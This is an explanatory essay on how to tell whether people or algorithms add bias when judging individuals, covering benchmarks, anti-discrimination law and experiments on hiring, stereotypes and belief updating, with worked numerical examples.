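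The match arises because, as Onuchic explains, rational estimates for a group must average out to the group's true average, however noisy the signals. Vague CVs can therefore justify 1 of the 4 extra points on sex and all of her underuse of experience, but not the added gap of 3 points. Private information can't justify that gap either, because if she correctly reads references that the model doesn't have, they will raise some women's ratings and lower others' by the same total amount.

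If the label is sound and her ratings are honest estimates for all the applicants, the extra 3 points are statistical bias. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether that bias comes from false beliefs or dislike.

Decisions are harder to interpret than estimates. Suppose women and men both average 50, and a test points to 70 for half of each group and 30 for the other half. If w is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, the estimates are 66 and 34 for men and 60 and 40 for women. An employer who hires anyone above 62 takes half the men and none of the women, while one who hires anyone above 38 takes half the men and all the women. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, prove a general version for pay. If two groups have the same skills but differ in what employers can observe about them, some employer will pay them differently on average.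 If one group's observable traits are strictly less informative, no employer will pay that group more on average and some will pay it less.

A researcher who sees only decisions also has to guess at the decision-maker's aims. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) proves that any pattern of choices is consistent with accurate beliefs if every feature might affect what the decision-maker wants, or if the unobserved outcomes could take any value. To call a choice a mistake, the researcher must assume that some features, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the decision-maker's predictions, and that the unobserved outcomes fall within certain limits.

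### How the benchmark changes the verdict

The recruiter's gap of −8 stays the same in every row of this table, where a negative excess counts against women.

| Benchmark | Its gap | Recruiter's excess | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes (supervisors' ratings) | −5 | −3 | The ratings are equally accurate for both sexes |
| True performance | −3 | −5 | Someone can measure it |
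| Best predictor from experience and sex | −5 | −3 | Sound labels, enough data and a suitable formula |
| A deployed tool that gives 9 points a year and ignores sex | −9 | +1 | The firm would otherwise use this tool |
| Group-blind model | −4.1 | −3.9 | Sex should not count even if it predicts performance |
| Legal rule against any use of sex | – | −5 from sex alone | Accuracy is no excuse |

Realised outcomes are weak evidence of whether a single judgement was sound, though they seem the most natural standard, because even the best predictor makes irreducible errors. An applicant rated 60 who goes on to score 40 may still have been a sensible choice. Most firms also never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Chess endgames are a rare exception because computers have solved many of them completely. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and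 Mullainathan, 2016) uses these solutions to check players' moves in recorded games.

The best predictor from the same features averages over many similar cases and shows which features the recruiter misuses. Its gap between the sexes equals the gap in the recorded ratings because a linear regression with a term for sex matches each sex's average in its training data. Judging individual decisions against this predictor is still risky. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person.

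Comparing the recruiter with a deployed tool shows whether replacing her would widen or narrow the gap. The crude tool in the table would widen it by a point, so keeping her is better for women, though her gap is still too large. In a real example, *Picturing Perceptions* (2026) asked 283 American adults and OpenAI's GPT-5 which of two photographed people was likely to earn more, and compared the answers with official earnings statistics. People's perceptions departed from the statistics, but GPT-5 was substantially more biased and underestimated the earnings of every group of women. Someone who used GPT-5 as the benchmark would conclude that people add no bias, but the earnings statistics show that they have some.

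A group-blind model uses experience alone. Since men have more experience, its weight on experience picks up a little of the effect of sex. If half the applicants are women and experience has a standard deviation of two years within each sex, the weight rises from 4 to about 4.06. Comparing the recruiter with this model makes no allowance for the 1 point by which sex does predict the ratings. But the blind model may itself be unfair. If a blind risk score overstates women's risk, a judge who correctly expects less reoffending from women would appear to add bias against men. Rambachan and Roth note that letting a model use race can sometimes reduce its racial discrimination.

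These benchmarks hold different things constant, and that choice alone can reverse a finding. In *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), Bohren, Hull and Imas imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. A nurse takes each patient's history and passes a file to the doctor. The first economist gives doctors identical files and finds them slightly less likely to recommend screening for white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that Black patients get slightly fewer recommendations, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients who turn out to have the same cancer status and finds white patients much more likely to get a recommendation, largely because Black patients know less about their relatives' illnesses. All three findings can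 be right. The doctors may be partly correcting for the nurses' habits, and the first economist would record that correction as bias against white patients.

An experiment with hiring managers in the same paper shows how much this can matter. An earlier study had found that employers advanced Black applicants for entry-level jobs less often. Bohren and colleagues created CVs with the thinner work history that such treatment would produce and gave them distinctively Black names. Managers rated these about 0.2 standard deviations below CVs with white names and ordinary work histories. When the work histories were alike, the difference between Black and white names was small and not statistically significant. In the formula, c was near zero and almost the whole gap came from bD, so whether the managers added bias depends on β. If thin experience made people less productive, rating them lower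 was accurate. If thin experience only reflected earlier employers' prejudice, the managers gave it too much weight, even though the researchers had told them why the work histories differed.

### When even accurate use counts as discrimination

A recruiter whose predictions match the best statistical benchmark may still be breaking the law. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which covers intentional discrimination and explicit use of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule has an unjustified effect on one group. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, though *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) criticizes the ban on indirect discrimination for not giving a clear-cut rule.

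The strictest reading of disparate treatment requires c to be zero, whatever the data show. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives a formal version: a decision is biased if changing only the protected features would change it. By this standard, all 5 points that the recruiter takes off for being a woman count as bias, and her underuse of experience does not offset any of them. The benchmark is also biased, because it takes off 1 point. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) warns that fairness researchers often oversimplify the legal concept of disparate treatment by equating it with any use of a protected variable.

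In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers connect the strict reading to "anticlassification", the view that sorting people by race or sex is itself discriminatory. The rival view, "antisubordination", is that a policy should be judged by its effects on disadvantaged groups. This view could support a group-aware risk score if a group-blind one would lead to more women being jailed.

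The US Constitution's equal protection rule, which binds the government, mostly follows the first view but allows exceptions. A policy that uses race must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, while one that uses gender needs only an important interest and a substantial connection to it. According to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), the government may therefore have more freedom to use gender than race in an algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using gender did not violate due process because it served to make the predictions more accurate, and declined to rule on equal protection.

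When Nyarko and colleagues wrote in 2020, university admissions were the best-known setting in which American courts allowed race to be considered. The Supreme Court ended that in 2023 with *Students for Fair Admissions*. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) suggests that an algorithm designed to favour a disadvantaged group would now probably be illegal in the United States, but might be easier to justify in the European Union. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for variables that closely track race, such as a zip code or high school, so removing race as an input does not settle whether an algorithm is legal.

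The 3 points that women lose through experience count as disparate impact. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that in employment, housing and lending, a policy that produces such a disparity can be discriminatory unless the business really needs the policy. It argues that even a model trained on representative data can discriminate in this way, and that COMPAS does. The employer in the recruiting example has a fair defence, because experience does predict performance. Duke Power, the defendant in a landmark Supreme Court case that Bohren and colleagues discuss, had no such defence, because the high-school diploma it required for transfers between jobs had no bearing on employees' ability to do the work. The requirement shut out many capable Black employees. In that case c was zero, and the discrimination came entirely from giving weight to a feature whose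 β was zero.

The source of a gap therefore affects which legal remedy applies. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that separating the sources can be very difficult, but is easier when an algorithm is involved because investigators can examine its objective and the data its developers chose.

Public support for group-blind tools seems to depend on their effects. In experiments by Nyarko and colleagues, members of the public, lawyers and computer scientists initially preferred risk scores that ignore race and gender. Many more accepted the use of these attributes after reading a short passage about how ignoring them could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants. Nyarko and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 100 online workers, in which 21% thought it fair to use race and 42% thought it fair if it made the predictions more accurate.

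### Whether the benchmark predicts the right thing

All of these comparisons are uninformative if the benchmark predicts something other than the intended outcome. One safeguard is what psychologists call discriminant validity. A depression questionnaire lacks it if it measures anxiety just as well. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for predictive models. The analyst names at least one permissible outcome, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race, and checks whether the model's score predicts the permissible outcome better.

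The analyst first uses separate data to convert the score into a probability for each outcome, so that even a score built to predict grades predicts race as well as it can. The analyst then calculates a loss for every person and outcome, which measures how far the probability was from what happened. With one permissible outcome, a signed-rank test shows whether the loss for the impermissible outcome tends to be larger. With several, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and compares the impermissible outcome's average rank with the average ranks produced by random shuffling. The model passes only if the data rule out that it predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible ones. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

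Coston trained a model on law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed easily for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for 2.4%. It failed for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of students. A version trained to conceal race also failed.

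The failure for race is weaker evidence than it seems. About 93% of the students were white, so a score with no information about race would convert to a 93% probability of being white for everyone, and the loss would be tiny for most students. First-year grades split evenly around the median, so an uninformative score would give everyone a 50% probability of being above it, and the loss would be much larger. Converting the scores separately for each outcome does not remove this advantage for race. Better evidence is that the original model scored a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white one about 89% of the time, a figure that does not depend on how common each group is. The equivalent figure for first-year grades was 63%.

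With rearrest as the permissible outcome, COMPAS failed the test for being under 25. It also failed for race, but only just, with a p-value of 0.0255 where the test required 0.025. The age result has a similar weakness, since fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25. But the ranking figures are close here too, at 70% for rearrest, 69% for age and 68% for race. COMPAS was therefore barely better at distinguishing people who would be rearrested from those who wouldn't than at distinguishing people under 25 from older people.

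Passing the test does not prove that the label is sound. In the recruiting example, a model could predict supervisors' ratings much better than it predicts sex and still inherit the ratings' full 2-point error, because the test does not compare the ratings with actual performance. Researchers could also apply the test to the recruiter's own ratings, with the same limitation.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

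We have to compare the person with the benchmark on the same cases. Suppose the recruiter rates only a shortlist on which women and men have equal experience, while the model scores all the applicants. Her gap on the shortlist is −5, the same as the model's gap for the full pool, so she appears to add nothing. But the model's gap on the shortlist is only −1, so she adds −4.

The person and the model also need the same information. In the example with vague CVs, poor information changed the recruiter's weights, and a researcher who compared only the weights on sex would have mistaken her rational response for bias. Experimenters can avoid this by giving the person and the model identical files. They should also decide and report whether the model may use sex, since a person can usually infer it from a name.

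The recruiter and the model also have to be predicting the same outcome. If she is predicting who will still be with the firm in five years and the model is predicting first-year ratings, her extra 3 points may reflect an accurate forecast of retention rather than bias.

Stakes change what people report, even when their beliefs are accurate. Suppose the recruiter has less information about women, so that the standard deviation of her uncertainty is 16 points for women and 10 for men. A bad hire would hurt her more than missing a good one, so she lowers each rating by half the standard deviation, which is 8 points for women and 5 for men. This produces the entire added gap of 3 points, and together with the vague CVs it gives exactly the weights she started with, 3 for each year of experience and −5 for being a woman. A model fitted to minimise squared error makes no such deduction. To compare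 the two fairly, a researcher would have to ask the recruiter for her best guess and pay her for accuracy.

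## Giving the protected attribute too much weight

A recruiter with vague CVs can rightly put more weight on sex than a benchmark does, but only as much as the true group averages and the quality of her information justify. Any weight beyond that is overweighting. She may overweight sex because she believes the groups differ more than they do, because she misjudges how far an applicant's file should change her mind, or because she dislikes women.

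### Exaggerating a real difference

Florida has a larger share of old people than the rest of the United States, and someone who knows this may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old. In 2016 Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues traced such stereotypes to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how common a trait is in a group by how much more common it is there than elsewhere. As Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel explain in *Seeing What Is Representative* (2023), the model can be written as

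believed share = k × true share × (true share ÷ share in the comparison group)^θ

where θ is the strength of the habit and k rescales the believed shares so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that 40% of men and 30% of women offend again. If θ is zero, beliefs are accurate. If θ is 0.5, the believed rates are about 45% and 26%, and a gap of 10 points has become one of nearly 20.

If two groups are alike, the ratio in brackets equals 1 and there is no difference to exaggerate. The model therefore explains beliefs that exaggerate a real difference between groups, but not beliefs that get the direction of the difference wrong.

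False beliefs can also come from missing information. Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who knows the averages for two groups but doesn't know that the more capable members of one group are more likely to apply. Experience may not correct the mistake, because an employer who avoids a group learns little about it. Onuchic surveys several models of such "learning traps".

Kenneth Arrow raised a well-known objection to explaining discrimination by dislike. He argued that employers who turn away productive workers earn less, so unprejudiced competitors should eventually replace them. Onuchic describes later models in which prejudice survives because looking for a job takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers become more willing to accept a poor offer, and even unprejudiced employers can then pay them less. Arrow's objection has little force for judges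 because they have no competitors to replace them.

### Why false beliefs and dislike look alike

Suppose an employer sees one test score per applicant and estimates productivity by averaging that score with what he believes is the average for the applicant's group. He hires men who score at least 50 and women who score at least 60. Each row of the table explains this behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | Believed average, men | Believed average, women | Productivity he requires of men | Productivity he requires of women |
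|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of women | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Low opinion of women's productivity | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Some of each | 50 | 45 | 50 | 52.5 |

Bohren and colleagues call the full set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. A study that sends employers identical CVs under different names can at best find which curve an employer is on, not where on that curve the employer is.

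Data on actual productivity are of limited help. If women and men both average 50, the data rule out accurate prediction as the explanation, but any of the three rows could still describe the employer. If women average 40, the second row describes accurate prediction, but an employer who wrongly thinks the sexes are equal and dislikes women would behave the same way.

The direct solution is to ask employers what they believe. Researchers can also give them more scores from the same test. With four scores per applicant, the individual evidence should get a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The employer with a low opinion of women would then hire women from an average score of 52.5, while the employer who dislikes women would still require 56.25. With many more scores, the two cut-offs would approach 50 and 55, and only the part due to dislike would remain. The extra evidence has to be of the same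 kind, because an employer might think other evidence, such as a degree, is more informative about men than about women. Researchers can also tell employers the true averages and see whether their decisions change.

### An experiment that measured beliefs

Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 online workers, 392 in the United States and 197 in India, to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people from the two countries acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which listed age, sex, country and details such as favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. Employers earned one cent for each question a hired worker had answered correctly, so one cent of pay was equivalent to one correct answer. A random price decided whether the hire went ahead, which gave employers a reason to state what they thought the worker was worth.

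The employers then estimated the average score of each group. Half of them could earn a large bonus for accuracy, but their answers were nearly the same as the other half's, so the employers were probably reporting what they believed. The table shows the gaps in points.

| Comparison | Gap in wage offers | Gap in true scores | Gap in believed scores | Believed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indians over Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 | +3.37 |
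| Men over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | −1.43 |
| Younger over older | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | +1.47 |

The true gaps for country and age were not statistically significant, and neither was the wage gap for age.

Employers offered Americans less than Indians, even though Americans scored slightly higher on the task. Employers believed Indians were better at it, by more than the difference in pay. A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would infer 2.79 points of prejudice against Americans. Accounting for what employers actually believed leaves 0.58 points of unexplained treatment against Indians. Assuming accurate beliefs would also suggest 2.27 points of prejudice against men, much of which disappears once employers' actual beliefs are taken into account.

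Only the age result resembles the exaggeration that Bordalo and colleagues describe, and the actual difference between age groups could be due to chance. Employers were wrong about the direction of the difference between countries. They were right about the direction of the difference between the sexes but underestimated its size. The gap in their offers to men and women was less than a third of the gap in scores, so they gave sex too little weight.

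Bohren and colleagues next told employers the true averages and had each make offers for 10 more workers. The premium for Indians, which the scores did not justify, halved from 2.14 points to 1.07. The gap between men and women, which the scores did justify, grew from 1.05 to 1.69, though that change was only marginally significant in the simplest analysis. The team did not measure beliefs again, and some employers may have adjusted their offers because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

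This experiment compared employers' beliefs with workers' true scores and did not include a trained model. The same is true of most experiments on overweighting, so they can show that people's judgements are wrong and by how much, but not whether a model in actual use would do better. A regression trained on enough workers' scores would come close to the true averages. Relative to that regression, the employers' beliefs would add about 3 points of bias against Americans and reduce women's disadvantage by about 1 point. A model trained on past wage offers would instead inherit the preference for Indians.

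### Combining group averages with individual evidence

Someone who knows the true group averages can still combine them badly with evidence about an individual. Psychologists use "conservatism" for giving new evidence too little weight. An employer who does this keeps her estimates too close to the group averages, so her estimates for similar people from different groups differ too much. "Base-rate neglect" means giving the group average too little weight, which makes those estimates differ too little.

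*Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination* (Campos-Mercade and Mengel, 2022) tested for conservatism in a hiring game with 320 participants at the University of Essex. Each session had two groups of 12 workers, identified only by colour. The advantaged group had four high-ability, six medium-ability and two low-ability workers, and the disadvantaged group had four of each. Workers could pay to seek a qualification. High-ability workers always obtained it, medium-ability workers did so 80% of the time, and low-ability workers never did.

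The qualification screens out the weakest workers, who are more common in the disadvantaged group. If everyone else tries to get it, qualified workers from the disadvantaged group are more likely to have high ability than those from the advantaged group (about 56% against 45%).

In each round, employers saw the make-up of a random selection of workers and chose between two workers, one from each group. The researchers arranged the rounds so that, when both workers were qualified, someone who reasoned perfectly would choose the disadvantaged one half the time. Employers did so only 23% of the time. Even when the disadvantaged worker was clearly the better choice, they hired that worker only 38% of the time. The mistake cost them £1.45 on average, about 9% of their earnings, and they did not improve over 60 rounds. Since the groups were arbitrary colours, dislike and older stereotypes can't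 explain much of this.

Halfway through their experiment, Campos-Mercade and Mengel moved the employers who had hired the fewest disadvantaged workers into one pool and the rest into another. Disadvantaged workers in the first pool became 13.6 percentage points less likely to seek the qualification than those in the second. Employers' errors in judging qualifications can thus reduce the number of people who have them.

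A second experiment used real men and women. In an online study, 515 British participants estimated how likely candidates were to have scored in the top half on a maths and logic test, after learning that 65% of top performers were men. On average, they gave men a 52% chance and women a 43% chance. They then saw five signals about each candidate, each right 70% of the time.

Each positive signal should multiply the odds that the candidate is a top performer by 7/3, so five should multiply them by about 69. That almost eliminates the initial difference, leaving a probability of 98.8% for men and 98.2% for women. Participants instead reported about 91% and 85%, a gap of 6 points rather than 0.6. Among candidates with five positive signals, they hired 96% of the men but only 81% of the women. Participants reacted too little to signals about both men and women. They were no more sceptical of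 good results from women than from men, and if anything reacted slightly more to signals about women.

Across all candidates, participants were about 7 percentage points less likely to hire women than men. Campos-Mercade and Mengel attribute roughly 40% of this gap to correct reasoning from participants' initial beliefs and another 40% to errors in updating those beliefs. The remaining 20% is unexplained and could be due to dislike.

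That split is generous to the participants because it takes their initial beliefs as the starting point. Men made up 67% of the pool from which the researchers drew candidates and 65% of the top performers, so they were no more likely than women to be top performers. Participants may have taken the 65% figure to mean that men did better. The candidates they judged also came in matched pairs, a man and a woman with the same result, so the true gap was zero and, by that standard, the whole hiring gap was excess.

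Esponda and colleagues found that group membership can also distort how people see the evidence itself. Their 241 American participants guessed the number of black dots in a grid that appeared for a quarter of a second. Each grid belonged to an "orange" group, whose grids averaged 60 dots, or a "green" group, whose grids averaged 40. Participants studied the two groups' distributions beforehand, and both stayed on the screen, which left little room for false beliefs about the groups.

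Participants who learned the group before seeing the grid guessed about 1.8 dots too high for orange and 1.7 too low for green. They also gave the group average too little weight, 0.16 to 0.20 instead of the correct 0.43 to 0.45. When an orange and a green grid had the same number of dots, the first error widened the gap between guesses and the second narrowed it. The resulting gap was about 7 dots, against about 9 for an ideal reasoner, and the shortfall was not statistically significant. Averaged over all grids, though, the guesses differed by about 23.6 dots when the true difference was 20, so participants overstated the average gap by about 3.6 dots.

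The distortion persisted even though participants saw the right answer after every round. But it almost disappeared with practice among those who saw the grid before learning the group, and their guesses were no less accurate. It also disappeared among people who dealt with only one group, so it seems to come from the contrast between groups. An employer could similarly have someone grade a work sample before learning who produced it. This would be harder for a judge, who sees the defendant from the start.

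### When better information shrinks the effect of a false belief

*Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when employers wrongly think one group is less skilled, more information about individual workers does not necessarily help. In their model, employers hold false beliefs about groups but otherwise reason correctly, and pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce.

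Better information corrects employers' false beliefs, which raises the average pay of a group they underrate and lowers that of a group they overrate. It also helps employers put people in suitable jobs, which raises a group's average pay or leaves it unchanged. If this better matching mostly benefits the favoured group, the pay gap can grow.

In an example from the paper, half the workers in each of two groups are skilled, but employers believe three quarters are skilled in one group and one quarter in the other. In an ordinary job, a skilled worker produces 1 and an unskilled worker produces nothing. In a demanding job, a skilled worker produces 4 and an unskilled worker causes a loss of 4. The table shows average pay as a test of skill becomes more accurate, starting from a test no better than a coin toss.

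| Test accuracy | Overrated group | Underrated group | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The gap widens between 70% and 80% because employers get better at deciding which members of the overrated group belong in the demanding job, while they think so poorly of the other group that even a good test result doesn't yet persuade them to put one of its members there.

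Escudé and colleagues identify two situations in which the gap reliably narrows. In the first, the new information almost fully reveals each worker's skill. In the second, employers overrate one group and underrate the other, and the new information is too slight to change anybody's job. The second also requires some technical conditions, such as skilled workers being more productive in every job. If employers underrate both groups, or overrate both, more information can widen the gap even when nobody changes jobs.

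Near-complete information reliably corrects bias only if people respond to it properly. Conservative employers may not, as the participants who saw five positive signals showed. A false belief about a group does the most harm when the file contains little information, since the employer has little else to go on. Conservatism adds the most bias when the file is informative, because the employer's estimate should then move furthest from the group average.

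### How accurate stereotypes are

The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that his field has greatly overstated the errors in stereotypes. In *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012), he gathered studies that compared people's beliefs about groups with census figures and other measurements, and found that the two usually correlated well. In a 1978 study, Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked Americans how Black Americans differed from the population as a whole in matters such as finishing high school. The answers tended to understate the real differences. Jussim accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate, including those about national character.

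He also argues that people rely mainly on individual information when they have it. A 1996 review by Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard supports this. Across the experiments they covered, judgements correlated on average at about 0.7 with information about the individual and about 0.2 with the person's group.

Correlation is a lenient test of accuracy, because someone who doubled every true difference between two groups would still get a perfect correlation. People who rely mostly on individual information may also give the group too much weight, since the right weight may be close to zero. Many experiments on how people judge individuals describe invented people, so there is no correct answer to compare the judgments with. Without one, we can't tell whether a correlation of 0.2 between group membership and judgments is too high or too low.

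The literature on the other side has weaknesses too. Bohren and colleagues found that 102 of the 105 economics papers they reviewed reported discrimination. This share is so high that selective publication may have contributed to it. Three of the seven papers that measured beliefs did not check whether those beliefs were accurate.

A stricter test for both sides compares the gap people believe in with the true gap, and the weight they give the group with the correct weight. On that test, the employers' results in Bohren and colleagues' experiment support Jussim on sex but not on country. The employers underestimated a real difference between the sexes, but believed in a country advantage that the scores didn't show. The dot-guessers' results support his claim about individual information, since they gave the group average less than half the weight it deserved, though their view of the individual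 information was itself distorted.

In the test-score experiment, participants' average belief started at 43% for women and rose to about 85% for women with five positive signals, so individual evidence mattered far more than sex. But the remaining 6-point gap between men and women was ten times as large as it should have been, even allowing for participants' initial beliefs.

The profiles in Bohren and colleagues' experiment included almost nothing about a worker's maths ability. A judge who can see a defendant's full criminal record has much more relevant information, so a false belief about the defendant's group should affect her decision less, provided she gives the record the weight it deserves.

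## Misreading the other features of a case

A recruiter who gives the same rating to files that differ only in the applicant's sex can still put women at a disadvantage by misjudging another feature of the file. The error creates a gap between the sexes if that feature is more common in one sex, or if it predicts performance better in one than in the other.

### Errors that identical files do not reveal

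Suppose 40% of the women who apply for a job, but only 10% of the men, have taken a long break from work. A break lowers later performance by 2 points on average, but the recruiter deducts 10, which is 8 too many. Her ratings are therefore too low by an average of 3.2 points for women and 0.8 points for men. This error adds 2.4 points to the gap between men's and women's ratings, which is the second term in the earlier split of a recruiter's gap. It would add just as much if she didn't know any applicant's sex.

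Misreading a feature can also bias ratings when the feature is equally common in both groups. Suppose half the men and half the women have degrees, and people without degrees average 50 points. A degree adds 10 points for women but only 2 for men, so women average 55 and men 51. A recruiter who adds 6 points for every degree will rate both sexes at 53 on average. Six points is the right value for applicants as a whole, but applying it to everyone erases women's 4-point lead.

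Whether a comparison reveals these errors also depends on the benchmark. A group-blind model trained on sound outcomes would give career breaks roughly the right weight, so comparing the first recruiter with it would reveal her error. But the model would repeat the second recruiter's error, because it has to give a degree the same weight for everyone. Revealing that error would require a group-aware model with separate weights for men and women.

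Studies that send employers identical CVs under different names would miss both errors, because each recruiter rates a man and a woman with the same CV equally.

### Guessing maths scores

People seem to have made an error of this kind in Gillis and colleagues' experiment on maths scores, although the team set out to study how an algorithm's advice changes people's judgements of men and women.

The team recruited 1,241 American adults online to estimate how well 207 men and 189 women had done on six maths questions in an earlier study. Each judge saw up to 12 profiles, which gave a test-taker's age and gender and whether he or she had a four-year degree. The judges made 14,248 guesses in all. Their pay fell with the square of the error, so it was most profitable to report an honest best guess.

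All the judges learned the overall average score and the make-up of the test-takers. Beside each profile they also saw an average from other test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. Each judge got one of six averages at random. Three pooled men and women: the average for everyone, for people in the same age range, and for people in the same age range and with the same education. The other three were the same averages calculated separately for men and women. When they registered the trial, Gillis and colleagues predicted that separate averages would raise the estimates for women relative to those for men.

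With each of the three pooled averages, judges put women below men, although women had scored higher. The pooled averages were about the same for men and women, so the gap came from the judges. They added bias against women relative to the advice they saw, and even more relative to the real scores. Separate averages removed the gap, leaving a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, but did not lead judges to put women clearly ahead.

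These results depend on how the guesses were weighted. Gillis and colleagues picked 24 profiles, 12 of each sex, that matched in age and education. Among all the test-takers, women were less likely than men to have a degree, so the team weighted the guesses to restore the real proportions. Without the weights, judges who saw pooled averages rated men and women about equally. Their mistake was therefore about education. They missed that educated women, particularly older ones, did better than educated men.

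An invented example shows how the two sets of results fit together. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees. People without degrees average 50 out of 100, men with degrees average 55 and women with degrees average 65. The judges think graduates of either sex average 60. The table gives women's average minus men's. For the last row, suppose that separate averages move the judges' estimates two fifths of the way to the true averages.

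| | Real proportions of graduates | Equal proportions of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | +3 | +5 |
| Estimates with pooled averages | −2 | 0 |
| Estimates with separate averages | 0 | +2 |

The experiment produced the same pattern. Separate averages closed the overall gap against women by making judges treat similar men and women less alike. That counts as more discrimination under a rule that similar people must get the same estimate, but as less discrimination when the estimates are compared with the real scores.

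The gap against women also shrank as the pooled averages took account of more features, which fits the explanation. A judge who knows the average for people with the same education is less likely to misjudge what a degree is worth, because they have less need to guess.

I would not lean too hard on the details, though.

The public part of the registration does not mention the weighting, and the explanation about education rests on only 24 profiles. The registered prediction has stronger support, since separate averages moved the estimates in women's favour with or without the weights. The 2023 version of the paper labels its experimental section "preliminary and incomplete". Gillis and colleagues say in the abstract for a June 2025 talk that the experiment confirms that leaving protected attributes out of decision aids can have unintended consequences, but they give no new figures.

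### Why hiding gender can widen a gap

The paper also contains a mathematical model of someone who starts with a false belief about two groups and then learns their combined average. Suppose she is comparing men and women who are alike in every other recorded feature. She believes that the men average 60 and the women 50, when the true figures are 51 and 49. She then learns that the combined average is 50, not the 55 she expected, so she lowers both of her figures by about 5 points, to 55 and 45. She has no reason to revise her belief about the gap, because an average of 50 is equally compatible with a gap of 10 points or 2.

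Separate averages do give her a reason. In the simplest version of the model, half the people behind the averages come from each group, and she is equally unsure about both. Her expected gap is then

with pooled averages: believed gap

with separate averages: (1 − v) × believed gap + v × true gap

where

v = (n/2)τ² ÷ (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

Here n is the number of people behind the averages, σ is the standard deviation of individual scores within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of her initial beliefs about each group's average. As the amount of data or her initial uncertainty increases, v gets closer to 1 and her gap gets closer to the true one.

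The next table gives an example with 144 men and 144 women, σ = 20 and τ = 5, so v = 0.9. The last column is the expected squared error beyond the irreducible error.

| Who makes the estimate | Average used | Gap in men's favour (true gap: 2) | Avoidable squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Pooled | 0 | 2.4 |
| Algorithm alone | Separate | 2 | 2.8 |
| Person | None | 10 | 41.0 |
| Person | Pooled | 10 | 17.4 |
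| Person | Separate | 2.8 | 2.7 |

If the algorithm decides alone, pooling removes the gap. In this example it also makes the estimates slightly more accurate, because each separate average is based on half as many people. Separate averages are more accurate for the algorithm only when the true gap exceeds 2σ/√n, which is about 2.4 points here. If a person decides, separate averages work better. They cut her gap to 2.8 points and remove most of her avoidable error, while pooled averages leave the gap at 10 points. A developer who tested the algorithm without the user would have good reason to choose the pooled version, even though it gives her worse advice.

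So the gap is wider when gender is hidden than when it is shown. Compared with no advice, the pooled average in this example doesn't change the gap and improves only her estimate of the overall level.

The result holds only if a person overestimates the gap, is open to evidence, and combines the evidence with her beliefs correctly. The participants in Campos-Mercade and Mengel's hiring experiments were bad at combining the two, and people like them would update their beliefs less than the formula implies. Gillis and colleagues themselves say the result might fail if people have biased preferences or beliefs too dogmatic for data to shift.

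The experiment supports the model less directly than it appears to. The person in the model misjudges the difference between men and women with the same features, but the judges in the experiment rated such men and women about equally, and using separate averages for men and women pushed those ratings apart. The model's narrower point still applies, which is that a pooled average can't correct a mistake about how two groups differ. Gillis and colleagues accept that their theory would need to be extended to cover groups whose features differ, which is the situation that produced the gap in ratings.

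### Sixteen million guesses about how a street voted

The profiles in the maths experiment had only two features besides gender, so there were few places to look for the error, whereas a photograph comes with no list of features to check. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding what people misread in photographs. The task involves no protected attribute, so the study demonstrates the method and shows how people misuse features, but it is not evidence of discrimination.

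In March 2021 *The New York Times* ran a quiz that showed readers a Google Street View scene and asked whether most voters in that neighbourhood had backed Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. The quiz used 10,000 scenes and collected 16,135,392 guesses, about 1,600 per scene. The correct answers come from election results, which are available for every scene and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the photographs.

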